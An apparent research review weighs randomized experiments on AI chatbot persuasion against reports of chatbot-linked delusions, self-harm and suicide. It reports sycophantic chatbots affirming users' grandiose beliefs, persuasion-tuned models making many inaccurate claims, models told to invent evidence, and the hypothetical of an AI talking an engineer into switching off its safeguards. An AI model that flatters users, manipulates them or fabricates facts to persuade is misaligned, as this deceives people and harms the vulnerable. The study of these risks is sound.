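# AI persuasion experiments and chatbot crisis cases as evidence of manipulation risk

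## What is being compared, and how each side is measured

Two kinds of evidence bear on whether AI chatbots can manipulate the people who talk with them. In randomized experiments, researchers randomly assign participants either to talk with a chatbot that argues for a position or to a comparison group, and then measure their opinions. Crisis cases are reports of a suicide, self-harm, a violent act or a break with reality that someone attributes partly to heavy chatbot use. Both concern large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

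Participants in the experiments are typically paid volunteers from online panels who chat for about 8 to 14 minutes on a set topic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three political experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The average conversation lasted 9 minutes and seven turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

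People in crisis cases have usually talked with a chatbot for months, often about their own lives. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, and in the 64 that gave a duration, the median was 12 months of use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 users, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or roughly 250 conversations per person. The median conversation had 14 messages, about the same as seven turns in an experiment, though some were far longer and the mean was about 82 messages. Exposure means how long, how often and over what period a person talks with a chatbot. Much of the difference in exposure between these users and experiment participants lies in how many times the users came back.

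Besides exposure, crisis cases differ from the experiments in self-selection, because users decided for themselves whether to talk to the chatbot, how much, and about what. A chatbot with access to months of earlier conversations also has more material for personalization (fitting messages to what is known about an individual) than one that has just received a stranger's age and political party.

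### How a persuasion experiment works

The political experiments of 2025 followed the usual sequence. Participants passed a short writing test, gave consent and answered questions about themselves. Each then received one policy issue, rated their agreement with a stance on it from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in their own words. Most were randomly assigned to talk with a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again on the same scale.

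With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups nearly alike in age, temperament, politics and anything else that might affect the second rating, including things nobody thought to measure. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can then be attributed to the conversation.

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people rate their support for a new airport runway. Half then talk with a chatbot that argues for the runway, and the other half talk with it about pets.

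| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the runway | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Chat about pets | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is 12 minus 3, or 9 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale. Because both groups started at 40, subtracting the final means (52 minus 43) gives the same answer. Statisticians call this difference the average treatment effect. In real data the starting means rarely match exactly, so researchers usually use a regression to compare the final ratings while adjusting for the initial ones.

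The pet group's three-point gain shows why the control is needed. People may answer differently the second time simply because the question made them think. Entry rules also distort the results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied only people who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have given an unusually high answer that day, and their next answer will tend to be lower whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). Belief fell by 14.6 points in the treated group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by 1.4 points in the control group, which discussed firefighters, the American medical system or cats versus dogs. The effect is therefore about 13 points.

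The meaning of an effect also depends on what the control group does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), control participants received information cards that favoured one side. The effects therefore measure what a chatbot adds to slanted reading material, which is a harder test than a comparison with a control chat about pets. The cards worked unusually well in the health experiments, and the paper gives this as one possible reason why the chatbot's advantage looked smallest there. Effects from studies with different controls should not be ranked together without some adjustment.

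### Points and per cent

A fall of 20 per cent differs from a fall of 20 percentage points. Someone who starts at 80 ends at 64 after a 20 per cent fall and at 60 after a 20-point fall. The gap is much wider for someone who starts at 30, since they end at 24 or 10.

Published summaries use both units. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, whose conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, summarised their result as a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent. On the scale, the treated groups in their two main studies fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than the controls. (These figures are provisional. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the journal *Science* is evaluating corrected results after the authors acknowledged inconsistent screening criteria and faulty rows in the public dataset.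 The authors say that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size.)

Percentages are more misleading when they compare one effect with another. In the 2025 political experiments, a model told to argue with facts and evidence was "27% more persuasive" than one given a basic instruction to persuade. The effects were 10.60 and 8.34 percentage points, a difference of 2.26 points.

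A shift of several points also doesn't necessarily mean a change of mind. A person who goes from 90 to 77 still believes the theory. Costello and colleagues therefore also counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale in their 2026 study. Of the treated participants who had started above it, 23.1 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group.

### How a crisis case becomes known

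A crisis case starts with a harmful outcome that someone connects to a chatbot. A parent or partner may find the chat history, a journalist may reconstruct the story, or a psychiatrist may mention the chatbot in a patient's notes. Lawyers also quote chat histories in complaints, as in the seven lawsuits that two legal organisations filed against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2025. Some users come forward themselves, often through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from AI.

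These routes overlap. Moore and colleagues found participants through an open survey and the Human Line Project. Journalists referred some of them, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came through a form on the Human Line Project's website. One person can therefore appear in a newspaper, a lawsuit and a dataset, so adding up the counts from different sources would overstate the total. But the total would also miss cases that nobody reported because the user lived alone or the family never opened the laptop.

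No ratings exist from before the first conversation, so researchers rely on written reports and chat logs. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read the 185 reports and judged that 102 described delusional beliefs. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reports also differed greatly depending on who wrote them. The share mentioning social isolation differed by 53.9 percentage points between first-hand accounts and those by relatives, partners or friends. Chat logs are more reliable evidence because they preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote, in order. Researchers can use them to follow a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms or elaborates them. But Moore and colleagues left out logs in which they saw no evidence of delusions, so the presence of delusions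 in all 19 doesn't show how common they are.

The larger problem is that crisis reports have no control group. If 50 of every million heavy chatbot users have a breakdown in a given year, and so do 50 of every million otherwise similar people who never use chatbots, then chatbots have added no breakdowns. If only 10 of every million non-users do, chatbots may account for the other 40. Crisis reports include an unknown share of the breakdowns among heavy users. They don't show how many people used chatbots just as heavily without harm, or how many broke down without using one. Even complete counts wouldn't establish cause, because users chose how much to talk with chatbots, and people already heading toward a crisis may talk with them more. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat their findings as a preliminary safety signal and draw no conclusion about prevalence or cause.

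### Persuasion, manipulation and validation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. For example, a chatbot that cites figures on airport noise is manipulating the listener if it invented them, but not if they are accurate. The listener's rating might move by 9 points in either case, so the rating scale can't distinguish the two. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation, but for this reason they call their measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics in the transcripts separately. They also distinguish process harm, which is present whenever someone tries to bypass another person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds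 and leaves the person worse off.

In practice, many interactions mix rational argument with manipulation, as Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues concede in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But El-Sayed and colleagues require no goal, only that a model's output is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

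That difference matters for crisis cases because the chatbots in them often validate users, affirming a belief, feeling or plan that the user brought to the conversation. Validation is often harmless and sometimes kind. It becomes sycophancy when a model agrees with and flatters its user even though doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. A chatbot writing such messages probably has no goal for the user, so a definition that requires one might exclude them, while a definition that covers reinforcing a belief by exploiting a bias could include them.

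The experiments mostly test counter-attitudinal persuasion, in which the chatbot argues for a position the person does not hold at the start. The conspiracy studies do this by design. The political experiments include many people who already lean towards the chatbot's stance, but the average effect is larger among participants who initially disagreed (15.2 pp) than among all participants (9.4 pp). A before-and-after scale suits this kind of influence but is poor at measuring validation of a belief the user already holds, because a user who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain only five points, even if the belief comes to govern much more of their life.

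### Average, extreme and cause

People who argue over the two bodies of evidence often treat three separate questions as one: how much the average person changes, how much the most affected person changes, and what caused the change.

Experiments measure the average effect directly but provide much less information about extremes. An effect of 10 pp among 100 people could mean that each of them moved 10 points, or that 20 people moved 50 points and the other 80 did not move. Researchers cannot identify who moved most just from individual changes, because part of each change is noise and nobody can see what that person would have answered after the other conversation. They can compare subgroups, but each result is another average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions in their 2025 experiments moved people by 15.9 pp on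 average, but the most susceptible person may have moved much more.

A rare catastrophe would barely affect an experiment's average result. If a conversation had a ruinous effect on one person in 10,000, a study of 1,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of including nobody affected that way. If one person in 10,000 moved across an entire 100-point scale, the average would shift by only a hundredth of a point. Crisis cases are rare, extreme outcomes of this kind. They establish that someone was badly harmed after long chatbot use, but without a count of everyone else, they don't show the average user's risk.

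Causation also means different things in experiments and crisis cases. An experiment can show that the conversation caused the average difference between groups. The effect may not hold for other people, in other settings or over longer periods, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt how far people would sustain demanding political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey. In a crisis case, the question is whether a particular man would have become delusional, or a particular teenager would have died, without the chatbot. A chat log can make an answer more or less plausible by showing what the chatbot encouraged and when, but it cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

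### Three views of the evidence

One view is that experiments are the better guide to manipulation risk, because only they separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life. Another is that crisis cases are better, because serious harm grows out of long, personal use that no experiment has reproduced. A third is that the two describe different processes. On this view, experiments measure how arguments change people's opinions, while crisis cases show what happens when a chatbot keeps affirming beliefs people already have.

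## The case for experiments: political persuasion and contests with experts

The first reason to trust experiments over crisis cases is that they can establish causation, which even thousands of transcripts can't do on their own. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a language model to rate 4,790 political conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The strategy most strongly associated with larger shifts of opinion was urging participants to act, for instance by calling their state representative. But a chatbot may suggest the call only once the participant has begun to agree, and the researchers caution that these associations "should not be interpreted as causal effects". They could still show that the chatbots changed opinions, because they had randomized who talked with one.

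An experiment, unlike a crisis report, also gives a plausible range for the average effect. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with ordinary people as persuaders and found that the AI models led by 8.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 9.7). A true lead of 2 or 20 points would fit those data badly.

News coverage favors extreme cases. About 900 million people used ChatGPT each week around the time the 2025 political experiments were published, according to *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, Investor.bg's Bulgarian account of a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson. If one in a million of those people had a breakdown in a given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 900 ChatGPT users. Journalists would write about the few with alarming transcripts, and readers would never hear about the rest, or about the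 hundreds of millions who had an ordinary week.

### The 2025 political experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive, so they randomized much more than whether a participant talked with one. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three studies with 19 models, from systems small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and 707 political positions. They also randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's views before arguing).

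Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. They estimated its effect at 6.1 percentage points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. A conversation with the same model added 2.94 and 3.60 points, respectively. Some of this gain may come from length rather than the exchange itself, since a chatbot usually writes more than 200 words over seven turns.

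Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points, compared with about 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. Instructions and later training could matter more, but the gains usually came with lower accuracy.

| Change | Added persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
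|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 pp | −16 points (newer GPT-4o) |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | +2.32 pp | −2.2 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 pp | −12.5 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 pp (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to select the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama3.1-8B, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a large developer or its safeguards.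 The same technique added only 0.63 percentage points to the effect of the developers' own finished models.

The accuracy figures come from an automated check of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It judged 81 per cent of claims accurate, but newer models weren't reliably better. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people who initially disagreed by 26.5 percentage points. With those combinations, the chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conditions.

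A month later, the researchers went back to participants who had talked with GPT-4o in the first study. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. (David Rand, one of the senior authors, told the news agency AFP that around half had lasted in Britain, as Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports, but the paper's own figures are lower.)

### Contests with expert persuaders

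An effect of 10 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person would achieve in the same conversation. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues makes that comparison, using 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In its first three experiments, participants chatted by text about a UK policy with either an AI model or a human persuader, and nobody told them which.

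The researchers tried to give the humans every advantage. They ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

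| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain of 1.0 percentage points in persuasion could be due to chance. Even the highest of 318 individual estimates for humans was 9.9 percentage points, four points below the AI.

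Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with an unrestricted AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Some people would probably have come to support it without hearing any argument, so the AI's 16.5-point lead over humans is more informative than the 48 per cent figure.

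A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage, but the result shows that the AI could change how people used a small sum of real money.

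These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 participants in the opinion experiments rated the same policies a median of 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

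### Are the effects modest?

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2025 results, Hackenburg, one of the researchers, spoke of "remarkable persuasive power". The press went further, with headlines such as Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who worry more about crisis cases sometimes call the experimental effects modest. Comparing the effects with those of ordinary campaign messages is a better way to judge their size than relying on such descriptions.

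Chen and colleagues made that comparison directly in August 2025. They randomly assigned some of their 12,988 participants to watch a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and others to chat with one of four models. They measured the share of people who supported each policy, so their results are in percentage points and can't be compared with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. The advertisement raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots also raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points. The advertisement on that issue failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the participants.

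The chatbots were therefore about 1.5 times as effective as the advertisement on one issue and 2.3 times on the other. Investor.bg puts the ratio of chatbots to television advertising at ten to one, based on a companion study in *Nature*. Chen and colleagues point out that the *Nature* study took its advertising figures from earlier experiments, with different participants and settings. Their direct comparison deserves more weight, although it covers only two issues and one of its two advertising figures also comes from another study. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time. Participants in the chatbot groups read a median of 614 words and wrote 68, which takes longer than watching a short video, so an advertisement may achieve as much per minute.

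In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, and this time the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 18.7 per cent of participants to switch sides, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were too close to rank, but Claude's lead over Grok was clear on the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another.

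Effects were smaller when chatbots argued about candidates in a presidential race. Vanguard reports that in the *Nature* study, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost four points in 2024. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points in 2025. About one in 25 respondents in the United States and one in 10 in the other two countries changed their stated voting intention. Rand added that a stated intention is not the same as a vote.

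The immediate effect on policy opinions is larger than that of campaign advertising or trained human persuaders, so "modest" is the wrong word for it. The word does fit the American presidential result and what remained of the policy effects after 10 months.

### Information or psychological exploitation

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which changes minds "by giving them reasons they can inspect" (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). If chatbots win arguments by supplying more information than anyone else, their success in these experiments is persuasion in Simon's sense and is little evidence that they can exploit people's weaknesses.

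Much of the evidence supports this account. In 2025, the instruction to use facts and evidence worked better than the seven alternatives, while moral reframing and deep canvassing, which draw on psychology, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 percentage points. In the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no detectable advantage over humans. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned then fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying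 the chat.

But the slowed AI also wrote shorter messages and took longer over them, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Chen and colleagues reused the 2025 instruction word for word in their first experiment and found no overall benefit. In their second, an information instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations full of named sources and numbers moved people no further than others did. The *Nature* researchers had found that chatbots became far less persuasive when forbidden to use facts, but Chen and colleagues suspect that such a ban makes a model worse at conversation generally. Information probably explains much of the AI's lead over humans in text chat, but it is less certain that adding more makes any given model more persuasive.

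The information account doesn't rule out manipulation. Participants in the contests with experts were poor at detecting false claims. Their suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. More claims may contain more good reasons, or make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. People may also treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, regardless of what the claims are. A chatbot that benefits from this tendency is exploiting a bias. In the column that Investor.bg describes, Olson compares the technique to the Gish gallop, a debating tactic that overwhelms an opponent with more claims than anyone could check.

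False claims may be no more persuasive than true ones. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Nearly 30 per cent of claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, so some of the measured effect must count as manipulation, even if true claims would have persuaded people just as well.

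### Why hyper-persuasion looks unlikely

Some people fear that AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a stronger power than any of these experiments has shown. A system with that power could persuade an engineer to switch off its safeguards, or a stranger to commit a crime. The experiments give several reasons to doubt that a short conversation can do this. If the 2025 trend with model size continued, raising the average effect from 10.6 to 20 percentage points would take about a million times as much computing power. The best AI persuaders of 2026 beat champion debaters by four or five points, and only when they could write faster than any human. Most of their gains disappeared within a year. Research on human influence also gives little support for this fear, since well-known techniques such as asking for a small favour before a large one tend to have small effects.

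Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI outperforms people in studies but argues that "there's no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild", although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the laboratory effects as a forecast, but it is weaker as proof of safety, because outsiders seldom have a control group with which to measure a covert campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations, though it is unknown whether those conversations work.

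The case against AI hyper-persuasion is strong for a single conversation with an average adult. It is weaker as a forecast, because one update to GPT-4o raised its persuasiveness more than twice as much as the trend predicts for a tenfold increase in computing power, and nobody knows what a large developer could achieve by deliberately training a model to persuade. Rand told AFP that the upper limit of AI persuasion still needs investigation.

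### Paid participants and borrowed topics

Critics of this evidence object that the conversations are artificial. Researchers paid the participants, chose the topics and asked about policies that most participants had little personal reason to care about. For the first conversations of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues picked positions with moderate public support so that opinions had room to move. A person whose opinion on railway policy shifts by ten points in an afternoon may be much less flexible about their marriage or religion.

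Several results weaken part of this objection. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. Opinions still differed months later, which inattention or a wish to please the researchers wouldn't explain. In the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found a statistically clear lead for the AI in 45 of 49 subgroups. Participants in the donation experiment could have kept the money, although it was only £1. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments started with beliefs that participants already held.

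The presidential result supports the critics, because participants' choice of candidate shifted less than most policy opinions did. If people are harder to persuade on views they are committed to, experiments on minor policies overstate how much a chatbot could change beliefs that matter. But the experiments left out conditions that might make a chatbot more influential. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, whereas messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. They also want researchers to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, because people may talk with the same AI many times before the effect of the first conversation fades.

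## Experiments on conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test of persuasion than policy opinions, many of which people hold loosely. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a wish for control or for feeling unique. If they are right, facts should do little to change these beliefs. Committed believers also tend to know more about their theory than the people who try to correct them. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because of this gap in knowledge. A general rebuttal seldom addresses the evidence that convinced a particular person, but a language model can respond to whatever that person brings up.

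### The 2024 study

In the first experiment, in January 2024, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They then described in their own words a theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, condensed each description into one sentence. Participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers analysed only those who answered 50 or higher.

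The researchers randomly assigned 60 per cent of participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo and the rest to discuss a neutral subject with it. They gave the model each person's reasons and rating, and in the treatment group they told it to argue the person out of the theory. Participants knew they were talking with an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes, and the model often wrote hundreds of words at a time. Everyone then rated the sentence again, and the researchers repeated the question 10 days and two months later.

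The effects were 16.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. The widely quoted figure of "about 20 per cent" is the fall in treated participants' belief relative to its starting level, which was 21.4 per cent in the first experiment and 19.4 per cent in the second. The second experiment left out the opening list of theories, which might have suggested theories to participants. The effect was 11.0 points in a smaller supplementary study that used a survey marketplace with less attentive participants.

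Most of the treated participants still believed after the first experiment, in which 27.4 per cent of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves the eater hungry. He said the longings behind such beliefs remain after the conversation.

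The results give Sutton some support. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Facts changed these people's beliefs much less than those of people to whom the theory mattered little. Costello and colleagues concede that they don't know whether the method would work on even more committed people, such as those who join conspiracy groups or attend their events.

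The conversations also affected beliefs and intentions that they hadn't covered. Average belief in the 15 listed theories fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. In the second experiment, treated participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory didn't clearly change, though it was low to begin with.

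A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The 2024 study is therefore a fairly clear case of persuasion rather than manipulation, at least in the content of the arguments.

### How long the change lasted

In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues detected no fading of the effect after 10 days or two months. Their estimates are consistent with a loss of at most about two points among the people who answered. About 14 per cent didn't complete the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

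By comparison, the political conversations of 2025 kept only about 40 per cent of their effect after one month. Costello and colleagues attribute their lasting result to careful thinking, since people who work through an argument tend to keep its conclusion. That can't be the whole explanation, because the political chatbots also relied heavily on facts. The political effects may have faded faster because people keep hearing about immigration or taxes from other sources, while few regularly meet new arguments about the moon landing. The follow-up was also fairly short. In the 2026 contests with experts, the policy effects had almost disappeared after 10 months.

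### The expression of concern and the corrected data

*Science* published the study in September 2024, and in February 2026 it won a prize from the association that publishes the journal. Four months later the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while editors investigate. The notice covers the inconsistent screening and the faulty rows in the public dataset. According to Phelan, an error in merging code had added those rows. The authors reported the problems themselves after learning that others would have difficulty reproducing some of the published values.

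The study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), has included corrected files since 29 September 2026. The first experiment now has 748 screened participants instead of 774, and the second has 1,346. The total falls from 2,190 to 2,094, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still gives "~20%" but includes no corrected effects in percentage points. The table of corrections is in a separate package with the code and replacement supplementary materials. *Science* does not appear to have published a correction by early October 2026.

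Until it does, 16.8 and 12.3 are the original estimates and may change. A net loss of 4 per cent of participants is unlikely by itself to erase effects of that size. The influence of the faulty rows is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on which people and answers they affected.

New experiments are better reassurance than a reanalysis by the original team. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, but the article, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, gives no figures from them. Other confirmations come from groups that include the original authors. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided or tainted the 2020 election. Chatbots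 that fact-checked participants' claims reduced their confidence in those claims, and people with the strongest beliefs changed most. An error in the 2024 data files can't explain results from new participants, but a flaw in the shared method could, so replications by outsiders such as Nyhan matter more.

### Why the conversations worked

In *Just the Facts*, a later experiment, Costello and colleagues tried to find out which part of the conversation changed people's minds. They divided 1,297 participants among versions of the debunking chat with GPT-4, including eight that each altered one feature. In one version, they told participants that the AI wanted to change their minds. In others, they asked participants to debate the AI, kept its answers short, or had it offer information without trying to persuade. Belief fell in all of these versions.

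Only the version in which the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence had no detectable effect. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's evidence and reasoning, and people who scored higher on open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more.

The strongest support for this case is the model's failure to persuade people without evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to that version. Participants' own explanations are weaker support, since people like to think that reasons persuaded them. Even the randomized comparison is open to Chen and colleagues' objection that banning evidence may make a model worse at conversation.

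Two other studies fit the same account. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the effect among people who thought the chatbot was a person, so it doesn't seem to depend on how people regard machines. Hopkins and colleagues compared arguments tailored to a participant's values with arguments tailored to their information, and neither worked better.

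### Theories about events that had just happened

Language models have probably absorbed many of the rebuttals to old conspiracy theories published over decades. Researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon therefore tested a chatbot on theories about events only days old, as New Atlas reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. They ran one experiment after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In total, 1,514 American adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of the two events took part.

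Participants either talked with a chatbot about their theory, read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, or talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. The debunking conversation had at least five rounds and averaged just under seven minutes. It reduced belief by about seven points more than the chat about pets did, roughly half the effect found in the 2024 study. When investigators had established few facts, the chatbot prompted people to question their own evidence and avoid quick conclusions. As more facts came out, it used those instead. The scarcity of facts may explain the smaller effect, but the researchers also used different models (two versions of Google's Gemini) and different participants.

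The chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet, so the fact sheet must have moved people by little more than a point. In the 2025 political experiments, a written message had about two-thirds the effect of a conversation. Conversation may matter more when people have specific reasons for a belief, because the writer of a fixed text can only guess at those reasons. The comparison is loose, though, since a list of facts is a weaker baseline than a message written to persuade.

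The researchers also tested whether talking with the debunking chatbot protected people against later conspiracy theories. A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first. People who had talked with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that someone would hide the truth about the second attempt, compared with others. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was inconclusive.

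### Chatbots that argue for the theory

All of these chatbots argued against false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kind of conversation could spread them. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated check classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

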